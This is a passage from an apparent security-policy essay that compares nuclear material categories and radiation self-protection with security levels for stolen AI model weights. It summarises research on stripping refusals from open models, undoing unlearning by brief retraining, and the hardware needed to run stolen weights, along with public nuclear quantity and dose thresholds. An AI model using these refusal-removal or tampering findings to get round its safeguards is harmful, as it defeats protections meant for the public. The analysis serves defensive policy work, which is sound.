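| Level | Examples | Category I | Category II | Category III | Category IV | 4 kg of plutonium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Assembled weapons and test devices | Any quantity | None | None | None | Category I |
| B | Weapon parts, metal that can be recast | At least 2 kg | 0.4 kg to under 2 kg | 0.2 kg to under 0.4 kg | Under 0.2 kg | Category I |
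| C | Oxides, fuel assemblies, solutions of at least 25 g per litre | At least 6 kg | 2 kg to under 6 kg | 0.4 kg to under 2 kg | Under 0.4 kg | Category II |
| D | Solutions of 1 to 25 g per litre, residues that need extensive reprocessing | None | At least 16 kg | 3 kg to under 16 kg | Under 3 kg | Category III |
| E | Highly irradiated forms, solutions under 1 g per litre | None | None | None | Any reportable quantity | Category IV |

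Suppose a plant has 4 kg of plutonium in solution. At 30 g per litre, the solution fills about 133 litres and is in Category II. At 10 g per litre, it fills 400 litres and drops to Category III. At 0.5 g per litre, it fills 8,000 litres and is in Category IV, although the amount of plutonium is the same. A thief would have to remove about eight tonnes of liquid or concentrate it on the spot.

Uranium has a similar set of limits, with Category I beginning at 5 kg of uranium-235 for level B and 20 kg for level C. Uranium enriched to less than 20% is always at level E. The research reactor with 60 kg of uranium at 19.75% is in Category II under the IAEA table but would be in Category IV under the American one. The American table is stricter for small amounts of pure metal, however. It puts 450 g of plutonium metal in Category II, rather than Category III as in the IAEA table.

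Many sites hold the same element in several forms. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Material Control and Accountability* (2023), the order that contained the table until 2026, adds them up by counting a kilogram of plutonium at level C as a third of a kilogram at level B. A site with 1 kg of plutonium metal (level B) and 3.6 kg of plutonium in oxide (level C) has an effective quantity of 1 + 3.6 ÷ 3 = 2.2 kg. This puts the site in Category I, although each part would be in Category II by itself.

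The table's examples don't cover every material, so someone has to decide where an unusual residue belongs. Under the 2023 order, a federal official settled any disagreement. The process leaves some room for judgement, but much less than a developer has in deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

### A figure of merit for new mixtures

Some proposed ways of reprocessing spent fuel would leave the plutonium mixed with uranium or with other heavy elements, such as neptunium and americium. Supporters hoped that these mixtures would be of little use to a bomb-maker. At the Department of Energy's request, Bathke, Ebbinghaus and colleagues calculated how attractive the mixtures would be, on a scale that corresponds to the department's levels (*The Attractiveness of Materials in Advanced Nuclear Fuel Cycles*, 2012).

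The basic version of their figure of merit has three inputs:

- **Bare critical mass** is the smallest mass of the material that can sustain a chain reaction as a sphere with nothing around it. A larger critical mass makes any device heavier.
- **Heat output** matters because a material that heats itself strongly is hard to handle and can damage whatever is built around it.
- **Radiation dose** affects whether a thief can take the material and work with it.

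The formula divides each input by a reference value, so that the three can be added together:

figure of merit = 1 − log₁₀(mass term + heat term + radiation term)

The reference values come partly from existing legal limits. Uranium enriched to 20% and plutonium with 80% plutonium-238 both score about 1. The IAEA exempts that plutonium mixture because it gives off too much heat.

If the terms add up to 1, the logarithm is zero and the score is 1. A sum of 0.1 gives a score of 2, and a sum of 10 gives 0. Materials that score above 2 are the ones a bomb-maker would prefer, and they correspond roughly to level B. Materials that score between 1 and 2 are still attractive, at about level C. Those below 1 count as unattractive, with scores between 0 and 1 corresponding to level D and negative scores to level E.

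A logarithmic scale suits inputs that differ so widely. Plutonium-238 gives off roughly 300 times as much heat per kilogram as plutonium-239, and on a linear scale all but the hottest materials would be bunched together at one end. Small errors also have little effect on a logarithmic score, since a material has to become ten times worse to lose one point.

Because the terms are added, one large obstacle can give a material a low score even when the other two are small. That score is reliable only as long as the large obstacle remains. For example, a hypothetical material with a mass term of 0.02, a heat term of 0.03 and a radiation term of 5 scores about 0.3, which is unattractive. If the radiation disappears, the sum falls to 0.05 and the score rises to 2.3.

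Bathke and colleagues concluded that all the fissile products, including the mixtures, needed strict safeguards and the highest levels of physical protection. Leaving neptunium or americium with the plutonium did not make it unattractive. Adding enough uranium lowered the attractiveness score, but a thief with some chemical skill could separate the uranium again.

The formula leaves out the weight of the stolen object and the time needed to process it. Both would delay a thief, so a good score doesn't mean the material is easy to steal or quick to use.

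### The dispute over reactor-grade plutonium

The longer uranium fuel stays in a reactor, the more of its plutonium turns into heavier isotopes, especially plutonium-240. Weapon-grade plutonium contains less than 7% plutonium-240. Plutonium from ordinary power reactors usually contains more than 19% and is called reactor-grade.

Some people in the nuclear industry have argued that reactor-grade plutonium is unsuitable for weapons in practice. It gives off more heat and radiation than weapons-grade plutonium, and its plutonium-240 emits neutrons spontaneously, which makes the size of an explosion harder to predict. No country is known to have built its arsenal from reactor-grade plutonium.

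The American government maintains that reactor-grade plutonium can be used in weapons. In 1977 it disclosed that it had successfully tested a device made with such plutonium in 1962, and in 1997 the Department of Energy stated that virtually any combination of plutonium isotopes could be used in a weapon. Sceptics reply that the government has never published the exact composition of the plutonium used in the 1962 test, and that this plutonium may have been closer to weapon-grade than what modern power reactors produce.

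Part of the disagreement is about which bomb-maker to consider. A government that wants a dependable arsenal has good reasons to avoid reactor-grade plutonium. A terrorist group would be satisfied with any nuclear explosion, because even a poor one would normally be far larger than a conventional explosion. For a state that has limited skills but wants a reliable weapon, Bathke and colleagues used a second version of their formula that takes spontaneous neutrons into account. Reactor-grade plutonium rates as less attractive on that version than on the basic one.

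For physical protection, the American government has the better case, because a guard force has to plan for thieves who would accept an unreliable weapon. Neither the IAEA table nor the Department of Energy's sets lower protection requirements for reactor-grade plutonium than for weapons-grade plutonium.

### Dilution and downblending

Mixing plutonium with another substance makes it bulkier and forces a thief to separate it chemically. The United States planned to dispose of surplus weapons plutonium by blending its oxide with other material and burying the result in New Mexico. In 2016 Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, objected that the Americans could retrieve the plutonium and purify it again. Dilution does allow this, although it would be slow and expensive.

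Downblending is harder to reverse. It means mixing highly enriched uranium with natural, depleted or slightly enriched uranium until the share of uranium-235 is too low for a bomb. One kilogram at 90% enrichment, mixed with about 22.6 kg of natural uranium, gives 23.6 kg of reactor fuel at 4.5%. Chemical processing cannot separate the isotopes again, because they are all uranium, so recovering the original material would require an enrichment plant. Between 1993 and 2013 Russia downblended 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its weapons programme and sold it to the United States as fuel for power stations.

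Plutonium has no convenient equivalent of uranium-238, which can be blended with enriched uranium to make it unusable in weapons, since nearly all mixtures of plutonium isotopes are usable. An operator can make plutonium less attractive by diluting it with other materials, but chemical processing can still recover it.

### Attractiveness in American civilian rules

The NRC, rather than the Department of Energy, regulates commercial nuclear sites in the United States. Harris and Rivers (2016), in *Rulemaking Activities for Enhanced Security of Special Nuclear Material*, noted that the agency had last updated its rules for protecting special nuclear material more than 30 years earlier. Categories based on quantity and isotope can require a company to guard highly enriched uranium dispersed through a large volume of scrap as if it were clean metal.

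In 2010 the agency's commissioners partly approved a staff request for new categories that would take attractiveness into account. The staff published the reasoning behind the proposed rules in 2015, but a year later the commissioners suspended the work to consult other government agencies. In 2018 they told the staff to resume, but only to turn the security orders issued after 11 September 2001 into permanent regulations.

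The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff then recommended dropping even that. The commission's *Enhanced Security of Special Nuclear Material*, a draft notice from 2019, estimated that writing the rule would cost $770,000 more than its benefits were worth, because companies already had to follow the orders. *Staff Requirements* (Vietti-Cook, 2021) recorded that the commissioners rejected the recommendation and asked for a full range of options.

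Reed (2023), in *Status Update on SECY Option Paper*, described three levels of attractiveness for nuclear material: non-dilute, moderately dilute and highly dilute. For solids, the staff would divide the mass of uranium-235, uranium-233 and plutonium by the total mass, including anything that could not be separated mechanically. For example, 2 kg of plutonium spread evenly through 98 kg of glass would give 2%. A 98 kg steel box holding the same plutonium would not count toward the total mass, because a thief could open it.

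By June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's priority had changed to a broad revision of its security rules. *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposes this revision, with estimated savings of $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years. Its list of major provisions does not include new categories based on attractiveness. In *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), the Union of Concerned Scientists strongly criticises the proposal but welcomes stricter protection against theft for high-assay low-enriched uranium, a fuel enriched to between 5% and 20% that many new reactor designs need. On this point, the agency has moved away from treating all uranium enriched below 20% as unattractive.

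Sixteen years after the commissioners first approved the idea, the rules still had no general scheme for grading material by attractiveness. The Department of Energy had graded its own material this way since the 1980s, so the physics was not the obstacle. The commission had to show that a better classification was worth the cost of changing rules that companies already followed.

### What makes stolen weights usable

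Dangerous capability is the closest equivalent in model weights to the isotope in nuclear material. If a model cannot help with anything seriously harmful, a stolen copy cannot either. If a dangerous model is stolen, the form of the file determines how much work the thief must still do to use it.

A model's refusals make its weights only slightly less attractive to a thief. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) found that refusals in 13 open-weight chat models depended largely on one pattern in each model's internal activity. Suppressing this pattern made the models comply with most harmful requests and had little effect on their other abilities. A developer should therefore give a model with refusals almost the same attractiveness rank as one without them.

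An incomplete file is worth less, but how much less is hard to predict. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and a thief who misses a few may still have a useful model. Gromov and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed up to about half the layers from some open-weight models before scores on question-answering tests fell sharply. They chose which layers to remove and briefly retrained the models afterwards, so a model recovered from a random half of a file would probably do much worse. Missing layers are also likely to impair reasoning sooner than the recall of facts.

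Encryption makes a bigger difference, because a well-encrypted file is useless without its key. But the key may be only 32 bytes long, so a limit on outgoing data that would delay the theft of the weights for years would not stop a thief from taking the key instantly. If the key is stored on the same server as the file, encryption hardly lowers the file's attractiveness.

Requiring less protection for weights because they are encrypted would also risk circular reasoning, as in the old British argument about strong vaults. A developer should first decide how attractive the weights would be unencrypted, then count encryption as part of their protection.

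To run the model, the thief also needs to know its architecture, meaning how the numbers fit together in the calculation, and needs a program to carry it out. Neither is much of an obstacle for a skilled team, because common file formats label each block of numbers with its name and dimensions, most language models are variations on published designs, and free software can run many of them. An unusual secret design would take longer to work out. The thief also needs suitable hardware, which can be much harder to get.

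Developers usually keep several versions of a model. The first stage of training produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but awkward to use. Later stages teach it to follow instructions and solve problems step by step. DeepSeek reported that turning its base model V3 into the reasoning model R1 cost about $294,000, compared with nearly $6 million for V3. Measured by cost, a thief who stole the base model would have about 95% of the value, provided they knew how to do the later training.

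That share has probably fallen. In 2025 xAI said it had trained Grok 4 by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error, on a scale comparable to the first stage. The finished version of such a model would save a thief much more work than its base model.

Different thieves would also want different versions of a model. A rival developer or a state might prefer the base model, which is a better starting point for its own training. Criminals would prefer a finished model, ideally one already specialised in hacking. The most convenient version for almost any malicious user is the one developers make for safety tests, which has the finished model's full abilities but does not refuse harmful requests. Developers therefore have reason to guard this version at least as strictly as the one they sell, even if only a few testers use it.

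By analogy with the Department of Energy's levels, a rough ranking might look like this:

| Form of the weights | What the thief still has to do | Nearest nuclear level |
|---|---|---|
| Finished model without refusals | Find hardware and software to run it | B |
| Finished model with refusals | The same, and remove the refusals | B |
| Base model | Train it to follow instructions and solve problems | C |
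| Incomplete file | Repair or retrain the model, if possible | C to E, depending on what is missing |
| Encrypted file without the key | Steal the key | E, until the thief has the key |

The last row has no equivalent in the nuclear table, because an encrypted file moves from the lowest attractiveness level to the highest as soon as the thief gets the key, whereas diluted plutonium takes time and equipment to recover.

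### Removing dangerous knowledge

Developers have two main ways to make the weights themselves less dangerous. Unlearning trains a finished model to do badly on a chosen subject. Data filtering removes texts on that subject before training.

Unlearning is closer to dilution than to downblending because it is easy to reverse. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) undid leading unlearning methods with at most 16 steps of further training. A model that fails a test of the removed knowledge may therefore still contain most of it in an easily recoverable form. Unlearning can help against ordinary customers, who cannot retrain the model, but a developer should not use it to justify weaker protection of the weights.

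Filtering the training data has worked much better. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some of them without texts related to biological weapons. The filtered models did much worse than the others on that subject and about as well on unrelated tasks. They also resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, and did so for far longer than models protected by earlier methods.

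The result is encouraging, but the attack was small. The models were originally trained on about 550 billion tokens, more than 1,800 times as many as the attack used. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the attack took about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, which one modern AI chip could perform in less than a day. A state that had stolen a model could use thousands of times more computation.

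Filtering dangerous material out of training data may work better on larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed individual fragments of text instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered models predicted medical text about as well as unfiltered models trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Even these models were tiny compared with those of leading developers, and it is uncertain whether the effect would keep growing with model size.

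Filtering a model's training data resembles downblending uranium in that a thief cannot undo either one using only what was stolen. Undoing downblending takes an enrichment plant, which few countries have, whereas many of the texts missing from a filtered model's training data are in libraries or on the internet. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was included in a request, so a thief might be able to supply the right documents instead of retraining the model.

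The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on DNA, left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) trained the model further on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans, and its predictions improved even for viruses it had not seen. The gain was limited, and on one harder task the model did only a little better than chance, so the filtering had some value.

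Filtering also works only for dangers that depend on specific knowledge. A developer can remove papers on a pathogen from the training data and still sell a useful assistant. It cannot remove programming from a model that its customers use to write software, and the ability to find flaws in code helps attackers as well as defenders. Automated AI research is even harder to filter out because it relies on mathematics, programming and general reasoning, which are among the abilities developers most want to improve.

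Even in biology, filtering has a drawback, since vaccine researchers may need the knowledge that the developer removes. A developer could train a second, unfiltered model for approved laboratories. The filtered model might then justify a lower level of protection against bioterrorists, but the unfiltered model would not.

### One use or many

The attractiveness of nuclear material refers to a single use, a nuclear explosive. Because the same physics applies to everyone who might steal the material, one table can serve every site. The Department of Energy can also count 3 kg of plutonium in oxide as equal to 1 kg in metal, and use that ratio to add quantities of the two forms together. There is no such conversion for models. Three weak models do not add up to one strong model, and a model that is excellent at biology but poor at hacking has no obvious place on a common scale.

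The thief's identity also matters more for model weights than for nuclear material. It makes some difference for plutonium, as the argument over reactor-grade material shows, but a state and a terrorist group would both want the plutonium for a bomb. People might steal the same weights to commit fraud, break into networks, develop a pathogen or catch up with a competitor. A model with no knowledge of biology would be of little use to a bioterrorist but would still be worth billions to a rival company.

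When a state and a terrorist group would value a nuclear material differently, nuclear analysts recommend protecting it according to the higher value. A developer could similarly rate each model separately for each serious danger and use the highest rating. The drawback is that the rating would rarely fall. Filtering out biology data would not lower the protection a model needs if its hacking ability already required the same level, so the developer would need some other reason to pay for the filtering.

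## Radiation as a barrier to theft and computing power as a barrier to use

Spent fuel emits enough radiation to injure or kill an unprotected thief, so nuclear rules accept weaker security for some irradiated material. A similar argument exists for AI models. A large model needs expensive chips to run, so stolen weights might be useless to a thief who has none. In both cases, the question is how far these obstacles can replace other security measures.

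### The self-protection rule

Fuel that was in Category I or II before it entered a reactor may drop one category while its radiation exceeds 1 gray per hour (Gy/h) at one metre without shielding. For example, used research reactor fuel that still contains 6 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium belongs in Category I by quantity, but the state may place it in Category II because of its radiation. When the radiation falls to 1 Gy/h or below, the fuel counts as unirradiated under the table and returns to Category I.

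States do not have to grant this reduction. The table's treatment of irradiated fuel is based on international transport, according to the notes that the NRC reprints with it. A state may choose a different category for irradiated fuel within its borders after weighing all the relevant factors.

American rules have used the same threshold, expressed as 100 rem per hour. *Used Fuel Storage Security* (Durán, Garrett and Garrett, 2010) says the Department of Energy would put spent fuel from power stations in Category IV, its lowest, if the fuel was above that threshold. *Security Issues for Long-Term Storage of Used Fuel* (Durán, Wyss and Jaeger, 2011) explains that the NRC's design basis threat did not treat such fuel as an attractive target for theft, which left sabotage as the main concern.

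The rule conflicts with radiation safety officers' aim of keeping the dose near the fuel as low as possible, because an operator who wants the exemption needs the dose to stay high. Many American research reactors had too little power to keep their fuel above the threshold, and their operators asked the NRC to lower it or accept another test. One task of the Los Alamos National Laboratory study *Special Nuclear Material Self-Protection Criteria Investigation* (Koelling and Barts, 1982) was to work out how keeping the fuel radioactive enough would affect the normal running of a reactor at the University of Virginia.

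### What dose would stop a thief

The NRC originally intended the threshold as a deterrent. One hour at that level gives a person about twenty times the dose that American rules allow a nuclear worker in a year. Most people would stay away from such an object, but an attacker who expects to die, or does not understand the danger, might not.

If attackers are willing to accept harm, radiation protects the material only if it incapacitates them before they finish the theft. Under paragraph 4.6 of Revision 5, states that face such attackers should therefore consider carefully whether to lower a category.

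Fuel at the threshold of 1 Gy/h at one metre would not stop a thief during the theft. A person at that distance would need four and a half hours to receive 4.5 Gy, a dose that kills roughly half of the people who receive it within 30 days. Koelling and Barts estimated that a careful thief would most likely receive 50 to 100 rem (0.5 to 1 Gy) from such fuel, and that nausea might be the only noticeable effect. Even ten times that dose, which could be fatal later, would not stop the thief at the time.

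A 2005 Oak Ridge National Laboratory study, summarised by Durán and colleagues, examined what radiation dose leaves people unable to carry out a task. Doses of 25 Gy or more appeared to incapacitate everyone within minutes. A person standing one metre from the fuel would receive 25 Gy in 25 hours if the dose rate there were 1 Gy/h, and in 15 minutes if it were 100 Gy/h. The Oak Ridge study put the level that offers "limited self-protection" at about 100 Gy/h, a hundred times the current threshold. Koelling and Barts had arrived at the same figure more than twenty years earlier. The Oak Ridge study concluded that research reactor fuel at the current threshold had no self-protection against a committed terrorist.

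Spent fuel from a power station is a harder target. Fifteen years after leaving the reactor, it would still give a person three feet away a lethal dose within several minutes. A typical assembly also weighs about 660 kg, so nobody can carry it by hand. But this fuel has its own entry in the category table, and the one-category reduction applies to other fuel, including the highly enriched fuel of some research reactors, which comes in much smaller pieces and is often less radioactive. The reduction is therefore most useful to operators whose fuel is least protected by its own weight and radiation.

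A threshold of 100 Gy/h would almost eliminate the reduction for research reactors, because very few of them could keep their fuel that radioactive. The NRC was considering a higher threshold in 2010, but the IAEA kept the old one in Revision 5 a year later. Keeping the old threshold benefits operators, because moving up to Category I can require an inner area, a strong room and yearly mock attacks, and the site may be a university laboratory.

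### The spent fuel standard

At the end of the Cold War, the United States and Russia had more weapons plutonium than they needed. In 1994 a committee of the US National Academies proposed that any disposal method should make this plutonium "roughly as inaccessible for weapons use" as the plutonium in civilian spent fuel. This is called the spent fuel standard. The National Academies' *Clarifying the Spent-Fuel Standard* later explained how to apply it.

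The standard applies only to the plutonium's form: its bulk, radiation, dilution, and chemical and isotopic composition. Vaults, alarms, guards and ordinary shipping casks do not count. The panel argued that if they did, bars of pure plutonium could meet the standard in a strong enough vault.

The standard is also an upper limit on how hard to use weapons plutonium should be made. The committee expected the world to hold more than 1,000 tons of civilian plutonium in spent fuel between 2000 and 2030. Going beyond the standard would add little security while this much larger stock remained, and the extra work could delay disposal.

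The plutonium could meet the standard if it was used in reactor fuel or mixed with radioactive waste in glass logs. A log would weigh 2,200 kg, more than three times as much as a fuel assembly, but give off only about a third of the radiation. The committee accepted both forms because the standard requires roughly equal difficulty overall and allows a stronger obstacle to make up for a weaker one.

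The panel rated each obstacle against three threats. It rated radiation as a low barrier to the country that owns the plutonium, because that country has the equipment to deal with it. It rated radiation as a moderate barrier to thieves working for another state or for a terrorist group, rather than a high one, because thieves who took modest precautions would not collapse at once and some would not care much about their health. Other features received higher ratings, including the low concentration of plutonium, which forces thieves to take a large mass of fuel, and the chemistry needed to extract the plutonium, in the case of a terrorist group.

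Even with all these obstacles combined, the National Academies did not consider typical spent fuel adequately self-protecting, and they wanted guards and engineered barriers as well. In a separate study of fuel storage, they judged that removing an assembly would be extremely difficult in almost any terrorist attack, but they still recommended maintaining protection and improving it where weaknesses were found.

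### How the radiation fades

About 20 to 30 years after spent fuel leaves the reactor, most of the shorter-lived radioactive substances have decayed, and the dose rate follows caesium-137. Its half-life is about 30 years, meaning that half of it decays in that time. After *t* years, the dose rate is:

dose rate = starting dose rate × (1/2)^(*t* ÷ 30)

If an assembly emits 10 Gy/h at one metre and its dose rate halves every 30 years, it reaches 1 Gy/h after 30 × log₂(10), or about 100 years. The table then classes the fuel as unirradiated, and its plutonium counts in full. An assembly from a large reactor may hold 4 or 5 kg of plutonium, at least twice the Category I threshold, so it would rise from Category II to Category I through radioactive decay alone.

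Detailed calculations give similar times. Durán and colleagues found that the dose rate from fuel that had spent a relatively short time in the reactor would fall below the threshold after about 70 to 120 years. Fuel that spends longer in the reactor starts with more caesium, so its dose rate takes longer to fall below the threshold. In 2010 American planners were considering storage for up to 300 years, by which time the dose rate from the assembly in the example would be about 0.01 Gy/h.

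Under a stricter threshold of 10 Gy/h, the assembly in the example would lose its status immediately instead of in a century.

Operators can at least predict and plan for this decline. A store opened today could leave room for stronger barriers, but its owners would have to rely on people several generations from now to build them.

### The hardware a stolen model needs

Someone who has stolen a model's weights still needs enough computing power to run the model, a process called inference. In 2024 RAND estimated that inference cost less than $0.005 per thousand tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes. At that price, a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, would cost less than $5. RAND described misuse of stolen weights as "eminently feasible".

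However, the price per token can understate a thief's costs, because a commercial service spreads the cost of its machines over many customers. A thief needs enough memory to hold the whole model even to ask it a single question.

Suppose the stolen model has 1.05 trillion parameters. At 8 bits each, or one byte, they take up 1.05 terabytes. Nvidia's H200, a common accelerator (a chip specialised for AI calculations), has 141 GB of memory:

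1,050 GB ÷ 141 GB ≈ 7.4

The model therefore needs at least eight H200s, the number in a standard server. Rounding each parameter to 4 bits halves the file size but usually makes the model somewhat worse. The rental costs below are based on $3 an hour per chip, which is within the range that cloud companies charged in 2025.

| Bits per parameter | Size of the weights | H200s needed | Memory left over | Rent per hour |
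|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,100 GB | 15 | 15 GB | $45 |
| 8 | 1,050 GB | 8 | 78 GB | $24 |
| 4 | 525 GB | 4 | 39 GB | $12 |

The memory left over has to hold the model's working data, which grows with the length of the text and the number of requests. Long documents could require another chip or two.

Renting eight chips would cost $576 a day, or about $210,000 a year. A criminal group could afford that, and it might not have to pay, since criminals already use stolen credentials to run models at other people's expense. A server costs several hundred thousand dollars to buy, but cheaper machines can work. In November 2025 an Apple researcher ran Kimi K2 Thinking, a published Chinese model with a trillion parameters, on two desktop computers that had 512 GB of memory each and together cost around $20,000. The model produced about 15 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read.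 This was possible partly because it uses only a small share of its parameters for each token.

### Serving many users and training further

Running one copy is the cheapest use of stolen weights. The thief pays $24 an hour for the eight-chip server whether it serves one user or many. If it produces 50 tokens per second for a single user, it generates 180,000 tokens an hour, at a cost of about $133 per million. If it answers 40 requests at once at 35 tokens per second each, it generates about 5 million tokens an hour, at a cost of about $4.80 per million, which is close to RAND's figure.

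A rival company selling access to the stolen model would need far more. Answering a million requests at once would take 25,000 such servers, or 200,000 chips, at a cost of $600,000 an hour. Only a few companies and states have that much hardware, and they would have trouble hiding a service of that size.

Further training falls between these cases. The usual method requires about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the machines must store data for tracking the adjustments as well as the parameters themselves. A model with 1.05 trillion parameters would therefore need 16.8 terabytes, which would fill 120 H200s before counting working memory. Training it on another trillion tokens would take up to 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. At 400 trillion useful operations per second per chip, the job would take 120 chips about four years and cost around $13 million. With 6,000 chips, it would take a month.

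Smaller changes require far less computing power. A thief can leave the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on, which takes little more memory than running the model. Removing refusals can require even fewer computing resources.

The need for computing power protects the public against some dangers more than others. A group that wants help with a biological weapon might need to run one copy of a model for a few weeks. Criminals who want to attack thousands of companies could use dozens or hundreds of copies. A thief with eight chips would gain very little from a model that automates AI research, because the research itself requires huge amounts of computing power.

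### Falling costs and export controls

In 2025 the research institute Epoch AI estimated that the price of matching a fixed score on a test of AI ability was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test, with a median of 50.

Most of this fall in prices doesn't help someone who already has a stolen file, because it came largely from developers producing smaller and better models. The stolen model stays the same size unless the thief compresses it, and its running costs depend on hardware and software. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 put the yearly fall in hardware costs at about 30%. At that rate, costs take six and a half years to fall tenfold, whereas radiation from caesium-137 takes a century. New chips may speed this up. In January 2026 Nvidia claimed that its Rubin generation would cut the cost per token to as little as a tenth of the previous generation's, although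 this is a manufacturer's best case. Rental prices can also rise when chips are scarce.

Harder tasks, however, increase the computing power needed to use a stolen model. Newer models often solve hard problems by producing very long chains of reasoning, and an agent may work for hours. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 model cost an estimated $4,500 per puzzle to run on a test of abstract reasoning. A year later GPT-5.2 Pro scored slightly higher for less than $12 per puzzle. A thief with the older model would have needed a much larger budget for such problems, but could have waited for cheaper hardware or switched to a newer model.

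The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China since 2022. The controls make large projects harder, but they can't reliably prevent someone from getting eight chips. The Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Even the lowest figure would be enough for 1,250 eight-chip servers. Chinese companies have also rented advanced chips in data centres abroad. In January 2026 the American government began to consider licences for H200 exports to China case by case, instead of refusing them by default.

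Supporters of the controls can fairly reply that the controls were never meant to prevent the use of a single copy. If China stole a leading model, a shortage of chips would limit how many researchers, soldiers or customers could use it at once, and how quickly Chinese developers could improve it. That would reduce the damage, but the state would still have the model, and its intelligence services could give the model priority on the available chips.

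### Whether a barrier can justify weaker protection

Radiation hinders thieves mainly while they are taking the fuel, although it also endangers anyone who later tries to extract the plutonium. The need for computing power hinders thieves of model weights only after the theft, when the developer can no longer guard the weights.

Spent fuel is radioactive whoever holds it. A model's size is also a fixed property of the file, but a thief's access to chips can change in an afternoon. A thief with no hardware can rent some, sell the weights to a government or post them online for anyone with a suitable server. The National Academies considered a similar transfer of plutonium when they treated theft on behalf of another state as a separate threat. Waiting helps the thief in both cases, because radiation decays and hardware gets cheaper. But storing stolen spent fuel for decades is dangerous and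 difficult, while a file can be kept on a few disks.

An AI rule that copied the nuclear one might lower the required security by one level as long as running the model cost more than a certain amount. Such a rule would be hard to justify at any level. SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop state attackers, who can easily afford eight chips and often many thousands. SL3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates, terrorist groups and industrial spies, and $24 an hour would not deter them. The case is slightly stronger at SL1 and SL2, because an amateur may be unable to run a very large model. But an amateur could still publish it, and companies should take most of the measures at those levels anyway.

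The best argument for a lower security level applies to models that can automate AI research, because only organisations with a great deal of computing power could make full use of them. However, those organisations are rival companies and major states, which are the attackers most likely to want such a model and the ones SL4 was designed to stop. The need for computing power therefore stops only the less dangerous thieves.

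Allowing weaker security for large models would also create a bad incentive. A developer could qualify by making its model unnecessarily expensive to run, much as a research reactor benefits from keeping its fuel more radioactive. Customers would pay for the inefficiency with every request, and a thief could remove some of it by compressing the model.

Computing power is more useful as an extra layer of defence. Cloud companies can check who rents large numbers of chips and cut off customers who run stolen models. This would work best against thieves who need to run many copies, and would hardly hinder someone who owns a single server.

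## Fixed nuclear categories and the falling importance of older models

The main limits in the IAEA's category table have stayed the same since the 1970s, so two kilograms of plutonium need as much protection now as they did then. An AI model that led the world two years ago may be weaker than one anybody can download today, so its developer has to decide whether to keep guarding it as strictly.

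### The same limits since the 1970s

Later editions of the IAEA's recommendations hardly differ from the table in the 1980 convention, which came from the 1977 edition:

| Limit | Convention, 1980 | Recommendations, 1989 | Revision 5, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, start of Category I | 2 kg | 2 kg | 2 kg |
| Uranium-235 at 20% enrichment or more, start of Category I | 5 kg | 5 kg | 5 kg |
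| Uranium-235 at 10% to under 20%, start of Category II | 10 kg | 10 kg | 10 kg |
| Plutonium, start of Category III | Over 15 g | No figure | Over 15 g |
| Uranium-235 at 10% to under 20%, start of Category III | Over 1 kg | No figure | Over 1 kg |

The differences are at the bottom of the table. In 1989 the IAEA exempted anything below "a radiologically significant quantity" and left states to define that quantity. It also let them put even small amounts of plutonium in a higher category if they saw a credible threat that someone would scatter it. Some member states wanted an early review of the table at the time, but the main limits were the same in 2011.

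The nuclear categories can stay fixed because the material and its physical properties barely change over decades. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so 2 kg of it loses only about 3 g in half a century, and that turns into uranium-235, which is also fissile and has a half-life of about 700 million years. Some of the heavier plutonium isotopes decay faster, but the table treats nearly all mixtures alike. The mass needed for a chain reaction depends on the properties of the atoms, which do not vary with place or time, and discovering a better bomb material would not make plutonium any less explosive.

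But besides physics, the experts who set the limits had to consider how skilled a bomb-maker might be and how much material was in circulation, and both can change.

### The dispute over high-assay low-enriched uranium

The dispute over high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU) concerns fuel enriched to between 10% and 20%, which the international table never puts above Category II. It began with an article in *Science* by Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024), who argue that Category II is too lenient for the quantities new power reactors would use.

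They trace the 20% line to the 1950s, when the United States began exporting research reactors. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the American nuclear programme, asked the Los Alamos weapons laboratory which uranium could be used in a weapon. The laboratory concluded that uranium enriched to less than 10% was unusable in any quantity, but that enough uranium enriched to between 10% and 20% had "weapon significance". The commission allowed exports of uranium enriched up to 20%, provided each buyer received less than a significant quantity. It set the limit that high partly because reactors using less enriched fuel would cost more.

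The commission later dropped the condition about quantity. After another study in the mid-1960s, its domestic security rules exempted any amount of uranium enriched to below 20%, and its successor, the NRC, adopted the same threshold in 1979. The reasons are still classified. Kemp and colleagues suggest the exemption seemed harmless because a single research reactor held too little for a bomb, and regulators thought simultaneous thefts from several reactors implausible. The commission's industry advisers also expected most future reactors to run on plutonium, which would have made HALEU a minor concern.

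Research reactors were once the only users of HALEU, but the American government is now supporting more than ten reactor designs whose cores would contain from several hundred to many thousands of kilograms of it. Kemp and colleagues estimate from unclassified data that uranium enriched above about 12% could be used in a practical weapon. They recommend keeping power reactor fuel below 10 to 12% enrichment, or else protecting large quantities of more highly enriched fuel as Category I. The second option would change the aim of protection from detecting a theft early, as in Category II, to preventing it.

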